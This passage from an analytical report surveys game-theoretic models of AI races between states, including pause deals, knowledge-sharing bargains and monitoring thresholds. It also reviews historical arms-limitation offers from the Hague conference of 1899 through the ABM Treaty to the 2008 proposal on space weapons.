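Even very patient states may not end up cooperating because, as in the stag hunt, mutual racing is stable as well as mutual restraint. An offer therefore has to promise the rival a good return and also change its expectations about what the other state will do.

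### A race that can end

The simple repeated game represents the end of the race only as a chance that the payoffs stop. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, adds a finish line. In each round, two equal countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* represents the added risk of catastrophe.

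When both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone cuts the other's chance from 0.5 to *x* and gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. In a single round, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable once both countries expect it, as in the stag hunt.

Researchers have long disagreed about which of these descriptions fits AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also brings a grave risk of war and loss of control, so two states that care most about survival should both prefer restraint. For Abraham and colleagues, the answer depends on what the two governments believe about *c*.

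In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*, and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. These are *C* if both keep to the baseline, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. Rearranged, the condition under which a grim trigger sustains restraint is

*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

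The left side is what a country loses by breaking the deal, namely a safer arrival of AGI and the better returns from a calm market. The right side is what it gains before the other country reacts. With *A* − *B* = 100, *x* = 0.3, *c* = 10, *C* = 3, *D* = 1 and *F* = 5, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, since the gain of 20 is twice the loss. Repetition sustains the deal only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one half. A round is the time the other country needs to notice and respond, so slower detection and faster progress both raise that chance.

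Repeated play can also make cooperation harder. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, starts with a single-round game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. It then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. The grim trigger works only if the victim can still retaliate, and a wonder weapon may remove that ability. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or misalignment.

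### Paying the Laggard in knowledge

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) focus on the gap between the countries and ask when a Leader could get the Laggard to show restraint in exchange for technology.

In the model, each state has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the Leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that hurts both states. The two states split the income from discoveries they both know, while the Leader keeps all the income from those it alone knows. Neither state knows how many more discoveries it needs to reach transformative AI, the breakthrough that ends the race. The first state to reach it collects a prize in every later period, and the other bears a loss.

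Under the bargain, the Laggard stops its research. Whenever the Leader makes a discovery, it gives the Laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The Leader keeps the final discovery that produces transformative AI. If the Leader withholds knowledge or the Laggard does research, both return permanently to racing.

The Leader gains because it is now certain to finish first. The Laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a growing stock of knowledge for free. Both face fewer accidents because only the Leader experiments, while the Laggard adopts what has already worked. If each state's research causes expected damage of 0.25 per period to everyone, the bargain cuts the total damage from 0.5 to 0.25.

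This form of restraint is lopsided because the Leader keeps researching as before and gives up only its monopoly on older discoveries. A Laggard that wants the frontier itself to advance more slowly would have to ask for a different concession.

#### Why the gap may need to be of middling size

A larger gap makes the Laggard more willing to accept the bargain, because it has little chance of winning and would rather have the free knowledge. It also makes the Leader less willing to offer the bargain, because the Leader would probably win anyway.

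The combined effect of these two forces depends on the value of basic discoveries. If that value is low, a Laggard far enough behind drops out without any bargain. If it is very high, both states want the income too much to strike a bargain, whatever the gap between them. In between, the Laggard will keep researching however far behind it is, unless the Leader shares. The Leader will share only if the Laggard is close enough to be a threat, or if accidents are so harmful that the Leader would share even with a Laggard that has no chance of winning, to stop it from experimenting.

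In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the prize for winning is 1 per period and the loss from coming second is 4. The Laggard prefers to race if it is one discovery behind, both sides accept a deal if the gap is two, and the Leader refuses if the gap is three or more. If the loss from coming second falls to 1, the Laggard will accept at any gap, but the Leader always refuses because it is no longer worried enough about a race. A larger loss from coming second can therefore make a deal possible, as long as the gap is in the right range.

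#### Why payment can fail where sharing works

The Leader could instead pay the Laggard in money. The Laggard would then neither research nor receive knowledge, so the gap would grow with every discovery the Leader made. Suppose that at a gap of five the Laggard could no longer race effectively, and the Leader could safely stop paying. At a gap of four, the Laggard sees that payments will soon end and starts racing while it still can. The Leader expects this and stops paying at a gap of three. The same reasoning applies at two and at one, so the two states never make the deal.

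This is another case of the commitment problem, since the Leader cannot bind itself to keep paying. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the gap stays constant and the Laggard can still threaten to resume racing. Sharing succeeds where payment fails mainly when basic discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far off. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the Laggard, and in some cases only payment works.

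The same problem arises at the end of the race, because a Laggard that fears how the winner will treat it may attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game, in which a state approaching a decisive advantage tries to show that it would not use that advantage against the other's sovereignty. The signal it sends partly determines how much it would later gain from exploiting the advantage, so a signal that reduces that gain is more convincing than a promise the state could break without penalty.

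#### What happens when monitoring is poor

Stafford and Trager separately model two cases in which the Laggard or the Leader can hide its research progress. In the first, the Laggard can do research in secret, but openly using its findings would reveal the programme, as would an accident. The bargain survives for some parameter values, chiefly when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or very harmful, because a secret programme is then not worthwhile. In the second, the Laggard cannot see whether the Leader has made a discovery, so the Leader shares one piece of knowledge at a time on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave an honest Leader with nothing to share, and the Laggard will take this for cheating.

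The paper's name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not diverting it to weapons. The bargain in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the model fairly well, because the states that demanded civilian help included several that could have built a bomb within about a decade. But some studies have found that states receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, which is evidence against the analogy. In AI, it is probably harder to separate what a Leader could safely share from what leads to the prize.

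### How much the rivals know about each other

A state's willingness to accept a deal depends on how bad the race would be without one. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster at 0.

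With two teams that know each other's capability, the answer is short. Let *Δ* be the gap and *s* the Laggard's safety level. The Leader can afford to be safer by *Δ* and still win. The Laggard stops cutting corners when winning is worth no more to it than losing, or when *s* = (1 − *e*)(*s* + *Δ*). Solving for *s* and adding *Δ* gives the Leader's safety level:

*Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

If the gap is 0.2 and each team regards losing as no better than disaster (enmity *e* = 1), the winner's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving *e* reduces that chance to 60 per cent. If the gap is at least as large as *e*, the Leader can be perfectly safe and still win, so an agreement would not make the race safer.

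Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams can raise the danger and, to their surprise, that more information does too. Two teams that discover they are nearly level will each cut safety to get ahead. That result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. In their model, a small lead raises the probability of winning by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. More information can now either raise or lower the risk. A state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety for no reason, while one that learns it is far behind may stop competing, which lowers the risk.

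*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when the Laggard, the state that is behind, deploys a technology before anyone knows how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the Laggard is not very capable, it deploys only if it catches up with the Leader. If the Laggard is capable and the two states are bitter enemies, it may deploy while still behind.

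These results complicate the case for inspections. A grim trigger works only if each state can see what the other is doing, so information helps to sustain a deal. But in a race without a deal, the same information can show two states that they are nearly level. If talks collapse after both states have disclosed their progress, both could be worse off than if they had never negotiated. This risk is smaller for a Laggard that is well behind, although revealing its weakness may lead to worse terms.

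### Agreeing on terms

All the models so far take the terms of the deal as given and predict whether the states will keep to them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states have to agree on terms first, and that the two problems interact. A long time horizon makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with the terms for longer.

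Fearon modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each state waits for the other to give in. In a simplified version, each state gets *w* a year for ever under the terms it prefers and *l* a year under the terms its rival prefers. Both get nothing while they argue. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount the future. Giving in now is worth *l*/*r*. Waiting costs *l* for each year of delay, but if the rival gives in, the state gains an extra (*w* − *l*)/*r*. A state is indifferent between the two if its rival gives in at a yearly rate of *rl*/(*w* − *l*). Since either may give in first, the average delay is

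(*w* − *l*)/(2*rl*)

If *w* is 3, *l* is 2 and *r* is 10 per cent, the average delay is two and a half years. If both states become more patient and *r* falls to 5 per cent, the average delay doubles to five years.

Rivals that expect to deal with each other for decades may therefore take longer to agree, contrary to a common hope. A Leader patient enough to keep an agreement is also more willing to wait for a better one. In the worked pause example, both states preferred a pause to a race over a wide range of possible odds for the Laggard, which left them a lot to bargain over. If both states think the race may end soon, they will settle faster but have more reason to cheat afterwards.

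Fearon's argument also suggests why weak agreements are easy to sign. A government that does not expect anyone to enforce a limit has little reason to bargain hard over how strict it is.

### Two recent models of an AI pause

Roussel and colleagues describe four outcomes, including "Subversion", in which the Leader pauses and the Laggard races. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between pausing and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcomes depend on how bad a catastrophe would have to be, compared with the value of winning safely, before each state prefers to pause. The paper's formulas give these thresholds.

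In a winner-takes-all race with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot, suppose the Laggard has a 27 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the Leader pauses, the Laggard can raise its chance to 62 per cent by racing, so it will pause too only if a catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad as winning would be good. If the Laggard pauses, the Leader can raise its chance only from 73 to 92 per cent by racing, so a ratio of 0.4 is enough for it to pause. A Laggard that expects the Leader to race will pause only if the ratio is above about 13. Stopping first looks far less attractive here than in the argument for pausing from behind, because the Leader cannot respond to the Laggard's choice.

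When technological uncertainty doubles, effort becomes a less reliable way to win, and the Laggard's threshold for joining a pause falls from 2.8 to 1.2. A smaller prize for the winner has a similar effect, so a Leader that wants a pause has another reason to promise to share the benefits of winning.

Gan adds monitoring and a chance to respond. Each state gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly breaks the pause and the other does not react in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the cheat is caught in time, it gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. A state therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. In the repeated game, the same fraction is the minimum discount factor.

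States also have to think that the monitoring is worth its cost. Gan's model uses only illustrative payoffs. In its main example, the deal holds for almost 19 months, until growing stocks of compute leave too little time to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to nearly 32 months, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If both states also commit to the same safety research and can check that it happens, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months.

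#### Who is harder to hold?

In Gan's example, the two states expect equal control over the technology if they race. If the Leader instead expects 60 per cent and the Laggard 40, the same calculation shows that a 17 per cent chance of detection is now enough to deter the Leader, but deterring the Laggard takes 43 per cent. The deal lasts about 3 months instead of 19. This differs from the simple repeated game, where the Leader needed the stronger incentive.

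The two results are consistent because the deals have different terms. In the simple game, the deal was worth 3 to both states, whatever their position in the race, which gives the Leader more reason to defect. Gan's pause preserves the gap, so it is worth less to the Laggard than to the Leader, while a successful breakout would be worth the same to either. The Laggard therefore has more reason to defect from the pause.

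#### Fear can weaken the threat to resume racing

Every deal in these models depends on a threat to race if the other side cheats. Carrying out that threat makes sense only if *P*, the payoff when both sides race, is larger than *S*, the payoff from holding back while the other side races. A government that fears a race enough may prefer to hold back even if the other side cheats.

In Gan's model, shared fear of catastrophe makes governments want a deal, but too much fear makes the deal harder to enforce. If a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the Leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to race is not believable and no amount of monitoring will deter the Laggard. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and the deal can then hold until a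 little after month ten. If the risk is 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but the gain from pausing is so small that within days it no longer covers the cost of monitoring.

### Which assumptions can anyone check?

The models differ mainly in what they assume, and governments can observe some of these things much better than others.

| Assumption | How the models differ | What governments can observe |
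|---|---|---|
| Effect of the deal on the gap | Constant in Stafford and Trager and in Gan; absent in Abraham and colleagues, whose countries are equals | The written terms, and rough measures of compute and public models |
| Distance to the finish line | A fixed chance per round in Abraham and colleagues; a fixed chance per discovery in Stafford and Trager | Very little before someone crosses it |
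| Value of a small lead | Decides everything in Armstrong and colleagues; only shifts the odds in Emery-Xu and colleagues | Partly, from the military and economic use of current systems |
| Speed of detection | After one round under a grim trigger; by chance in Gan; only through accidents or open use in one version of Stafford and Trager | Partly, through trial inspections |
| Danger of a race | A 15 per cent risk in Roussel and colleagues; several different figures in Gan | Accidents and safety tests, but not the chance of catastrophe itself |

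Acceptance depends most on two assumptions that are also the hardest to check: the distance to the finish line and the danger of a race. Each government will act on its own estimate of both. In most of these models, the two states have the same beliefs about the danger, so the models don't cover a Laggard that fears a race making an offer to a Leader that doesn't, or the reverse.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to a risk borne only by the player who chose it, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or after their opponent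 had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. The players were not governments, the risk was not shared, and the patterns come from exploratory analysis. Even so, the results are evidence against the assumption that a state will calmly concede once its odds are poor. They suggest that a Laggard is more likely to offer restraint before it believes it is losing, or after its rival has visibly held back.

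## How did earlier proposals to limit a race between rivals fare?

Governments have often offered to limit a race, and their rivals have usually refused. Six well-documented episodes between 1898 and 2018 include offers from the state that was ahead, from the state that was behind, and from a state that appeared to be behind but was not. These episodes produced two agreements that lasted more than a decade, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

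### Russia and the new artillery, 1898–1899

In the late 1890s France had the best field artillery in Europe, though few people outside its army knew this. Older guns jolted backwards when they fired, so the crew had to aim again after each shot. On the new French 75mm gun, the barrel slid back and returned on a hydraulic brake while the carriage stayed still. Early prototypes could fire up to 22 rounds a minute, according to *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914* (Stevenson, 2018). Germany, unaware of this, was re-equipping with a gun that fired between five and nine rounds a minute, while Russia's guns fired one.

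In February 1898 Russia's war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, warned Tsar Nicholas II that new guns would cost 130 million roubles. Russia was already paying for a larger navy and a military build-up in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow. Its rival Austria-Hungary faced a bill of 100 million roubles. Kuropatkin suggested that the two countries postpone new field guns for ten years and ban any that fired more than three rounds a minute. Both countries were behind in field guns and would have saved money under the proposal.

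The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, objected that Kuropatkin's plan would leave Russia and Austria-Hungary further behind everyone else, and that Germany would not let its Austrian ally agree. He also doubted that anyone could stop an invention from spreading. He thought limits on soldiers and budgets would be easier to monitor, and they would suit Russia because it had the largest army. Russia therefore never proposed the plan to Austria-Hungary, and instead sent the other governments a much broader and vaguer proposal in August 1898.

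Russia was behind in guns but asked for limits where it was ahead. According to figures from the Russian government's own newspaper, reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*, Russia had more than a million soldiers in peacetime, while Germany had 585,000 and Austria-Hungary 365,000. A freeze on troops would have kept the Russian army larger than the other two combined. A freeze on budgets would also have favoured Russia, which spent about 770 francs a year on each soldier, compared with Germany's 1,160.

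At the peace conference in The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a five-year freeze on peacetime troops and military budgets. The jurist Wehberg reproduces the debate in *Limitation of Armaments*. The German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, replied that an army's strength also depended on its railways, fortresses and length of service, which a limit on troops would not restrict. German law already provided for increases until 1902 or 1903. He also opposed a freeze on rifles, asking who would decide whether an improved rifle was a new type. Honest compliance would require each government to show its new models to the others. The Spectator reported that the delegates "sat thunderstruck" when he denied in another speech that armaments were ruining Germany.

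Germany got most of the blame, but Stevenson found that the British, French, American and Austro-Hungarian delegations privately agreed with Germany. French leaders feared that Russia, their ally, would deprive them of their 75mm gun to save itself money. When the conference voted on whether to stop improving artillery, nobody voted in favour, not even Russia. In the summer of 1898, the Russian War Ministry had decided to buy quick-firing guns, partly because it wrongly believed that Germany already had them. The tsar also came to accept that Russia must not look unable to compete.

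The conference banned a few weapons, including expanding bullets. On armaments in general, it expressed only a wish that governments would study the question, according to the ICRC's text of the Final Act. Within about a decade, quick-firing guns had spread to every major army.

### Battleships: a holiday refused and a ratio accepted

Britain's lead over Germany in battleships was public knowledge, because both countries announced their building programmes in advance and shipyards took years to finish a ship. By 1912 Britain was aiming for a 60 per cent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship.

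On 18 March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme, but that if Germany skipped a year, Britain would skip it too. In his example, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1912-13*, Germany would drop three ships in 1913 and Britain five. The two governments would not need to negotiate or sign anything. Britain risked almost nothing by making the offer, because it usually started its ships after Germany did and could wait to see what Germany built.

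Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913. In March, according to Hansard's *Mr Churchill's Statement*, he called it "an appeal of strength striding on in front" and said it would not change the relative strength of the navies. This was nearly true, since another year of building would have added five British ships and three German ones, keeping the ratio close to 16 to 10. But it would also have widened Britain's lead by two ships, and Churchill had told Parliament that in war navies should be compared by subtraction, not by percentages. On that measure, a holiday was slightly better for Germany than continuing to build.

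Germany refused. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied privately that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In February 1914 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had created the German battle fleet, told a parliamentary committee that Berlin would reject even a formal proposal. Maurer (2014) traces the refusal mainly to these two men, who wanted a fleet that could threaten Britain and saw the offer as a trick to stop it growing. The German government also wanted a political understanding with Britain before it would discuss ships. Tirpitz also worried that German taxpayers might like the idea. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912.

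Churchill also made the offer because his party was divided over naval spending, and a German refusal would help him defend the spending. The British ambassador in Berlin, Edward Goschen, suspected that the Germans disliked the proposal partly because Britain could later remind them that they had turned it down.

This case fits poorly with the argument that a Laggard will welcome a halt once it expects to lose. Clear-headed observers in both countries realised early on that Britain had won, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. When war began, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Maurer reports that by the spring of 1914 even Tirpitz thought more battleships would be counterproductive. But Tirpitz would have resigned before accepting a naval holiday, because accepting one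 would have meant admitting that his life's work had failed.

#### Why Japan accepted less

After the First World War, the United States had the money and shipyards to outbuild any other country. President Woodrow Wilson had proposed more than 50 major new warships, enough to overtake the British navy, according to a U.S. Navy history. But American voters wanted lower spending, and Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, saw a political advantage in limiting arms. In November 1921, his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap American ships already under construction if Britain and Japan scrapped ships too.

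The resulting treaty set battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. In the long run, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building any new battleships for ten years.

Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, not 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. It mattered because, according to another article in 1914-1918-online, the Japanese navy had calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent to win a war in the western Pacific, and the US Navy broadly agreed. Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, overruled the officers who protested and accepted 60, arguing that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford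 a race. As an admiral and the serving navy minister, he was hard to accuse of neglecting the fleet.

In return, Kato also secured Article XIX of the treaty, in which the three powers agreed not to build further fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Without such bases, the American and British fleets would struggle to fight near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Hughes gave up little by agreeing, because he expected Congress to refuse the money for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. The trade gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Japan also kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, that Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and let the other two countries keep or build extra ships to compensate.

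The United States had another advantage in the bargaining. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 per cent if pressed.

The limits on battleships held, but all the signatories turned to building large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio, and their influence grew in the early 1930s. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

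Germany and Japan both faced richer rivals that could outbuild them. But Churchill offered Germany only savings, while Hughes also offered Japan a safer position at home. And the navy minister who decided for Japan wanted a deal, while the two men who decided for Germany did not.

### Atomic weapons: which should come first, control or disarmament?

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but nobody knew how long this would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of America's wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they believed that only international agreements could prevent secret research and surprise attacks. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years. Officials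 who believed Bush and Conant therefore had more reason to bargain right away than those who believed Groves.

The first American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, came largely from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed an international authority that would run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry itself instead of only inspecting them. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its account of the report that inspectors who did no research would not know enough to recognise new threats. The plan left out punishments to avoid suggesting that the United States distrusted the Soviet Union.

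President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties for violators. He insisted that punishment be "immediate and certain" and that no country be able to veto it in the Security Council, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. Under the plan he presented on 14 June 1946, the United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working.

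Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months (Nuremberg.media, *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR*, 2021). Only the United States had any to destroy. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright. According to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Russian side, Moscow objected to an authority with such wide powers deciding by majority vote, because the United States could count on the majority.

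Each plan was risky for the other side if it broke down halfway. If the American plan had failed after inspectors had surveyed Soviet mines and laboratories, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known which Soviet sites to target. If the Soviet plan had failed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs, while a secret Soviet programme could have continued. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945. The two governments agreed in principle to eliminate atomic weapons, but neither could rely on the other to see the process through, so neither would accept the more dangerous position during it.

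The talks continued until the end of the year. In mid-December, Gromyko was still cabling the text of Baruch's proposals to Moscow (Gromyko, 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the report had no effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory, though the Soviet Union's closed society and ongoing bomb programme make it doubtful.

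### Missile defence and multiple warheads, 1967–1972

By 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were competing in both long-range missiles and the anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) meant to shoot them down. The United States was ahead in long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union was catching up fast. The Soviet Union was ahead in defence, with interceptor sites under construction around Moscow while the United States had none in place. President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that both countries hold back from missile defence.

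McNamara thought missile defences would cause the other side to build more missiles. Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 200 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a defence that can stop 100, the country will add 100 warheads, which cost less than the interceptors. Both countries will have spent money without becoming safer. A defence could also make a crisis more dangerous. A country that struck first would only have to stop the few missiles that survived its attack, so each side would have more reason to fear a first strike.

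This argument shocked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. When British ministers put it to him in early 1967, he called it "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked why anyone would look for the cheapest way to kill people, according to the British record in the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In another document from the archive (1967), he says that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would no longer be a threat. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons instead.

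Johnson tried again in June, when he met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, and said the United States wanted to discuss offensive weapons as well. Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by McNamara's claim that offence was cheaper, according to notes by the State Department official Read in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. A later study in the Reagan Library describes the two leaders as "Talking Past One Another".

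Kosygin may well have meant what he said, but he also had a strategic reason to refuse. The American proposal would have stopped the Soviet Union where it was ahead, while it was still behind in missiles. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021), a collection of documents from the period, finds that neither superpower would accept an inferior position.

By 1972 that position had changed. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the number of land-based long-range missiles, so limits on defence would no longer leave it weaker. The United States had also started to build a missile defence called Safeguard, which the Senate had approved by a single vote in 1969. Soviet leaders now had to consider a race in missile defence against a country with better electronics. They were also disappointed with the system around Moscow, which could do little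 against a large attack. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

The American position was weaker than it looked. *Special SALT Brief* (1972), an unofficial transcript of American briefing notes, warns that Congress might not pay for an ABM race and that the United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. It also notes that the agreements would not stop any offensive programme the United States had under way.

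The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defense sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site. They cut this to one site each in 1974. Each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, which could detect the large radars that missile defenses needed. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with 1,618.

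#### The weapon they left out

The United States accepted the lower number partly because it led in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. It first tested MIRVs in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The freeze on launchers did not limit MIRVs. Once the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, its 1,054 land-based launchers carried 2,154 warheads.

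Both sides had proposed a ban on MIRVs in 1970, but each wanted a version that suited its own position. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. It had already done much of its testing, while the Soviet Union had yet to start and would have been left without a weapon that its rival knew how to build. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up, and it refused on-site inspections. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so a ban on testing was the easiest part to check from a distance.

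The American government didn't push hard for a deal, because MIRVs were one of its main advantages. Officials knew the advantage might not last. The *Special SALT Brief* says the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs, while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon put them on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side of the talks, said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs. By the late 1970s American officials feared that the Soviet missiles could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike.

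### A joint flight to the Moon, 1961–1963

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and many Americans concluded that it was also ahead in long-range missiles, which used the same kind of rocket. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting about how many missiles his factories were making. Some official American forecasts were for hundreds of Soviet missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap".

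The missile gap favored the United States. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had, and the true number was lower still. By the time of that estimate, Kennedy had already decided to build more missiles. Khrushchev's bluff had helped persuade the United States, the actual Leader, that it was behind and needed to hurry.

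The Soviet lead in human spaceflight was real. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. Three weeks later, the first American in space made a 15-minute flight that did not reach orbit. On 25 May, Kennedy committed the United States to landing on the Moon. Less than two weeks later, he proposed at a summit in Vienna that the two countries go together. Khrushchev reportedly refused, then said "Why not?", and then insisted that disarmament come first, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025).

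Kennedy repeated the proposal at the United Nations on 20 September 1963. By then he was worried about his re-election and the cost of the Apollo programme, and he had heard that a joint mission might let him relax the deadline. Soviet diplomats were friendly at first. Gromyko, now foreign minister, called the speech "very good", according to Smith's (1963) news agency report, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. The Soviet press then ignored the idea, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Imagining a World Where Soviets and Americans Joined Hands on the Moon*. In October Khrushchev said he had no plans to send anyone to the Moon and wished the Americans success, in a statement that Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon* reproduces.

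In September 1963 the Soviet Union had no programme to land people on the Moon, the historian John Logsdon said in a talk that Seattle Astronomy (2015) reported. At the time, many Americans thought the claim that it had none was a trick. Logsdon described the United States as racing only itself. He said that Khrushchev was interested in Kennedy's offer until advisers warned him that working together would reveal how little the Soviet Union had. Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father had changed his mind and was ready to accept shortly before Kennedy was killed in November. These accounts come from decades later, so they are weaker evidence than the documents on missile defence.

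The offer also met opposition in Washington. It alarmed Kennedy's own supporters in Congress, according to *Rolling the dice on Apollo* in The Space Review, and critics said it would undermine the case for funding Apollo. In December 1963 Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. The following month, NASA sent President Johnson a report listing possible joint projects, but warned that space technology was partly interchangeable with military technology. The Soviet Union started a landing programme in 1964, after the offer had lapsed, but the United States landed first, in 1969. The two countries did not fly together until 1975.

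The joint mission Kennedy proposed would have required each side to share rockets and plans, while a freeze on launches would have required each only to watch the other's launch pads. That much exposure is hard for any state to accept if it has been pretending to be stronger than it is.

### Weapons in space, 2008–2018

In February 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty to ban placing weapons in orbit and using or threatening force against objects in space. The United States was ahead in military space technology and relied on satellites more than any other country. It had also left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and was considering missile interceptors in orbit. In January 2007 China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, which showed that it could threaten satellites from the ground.

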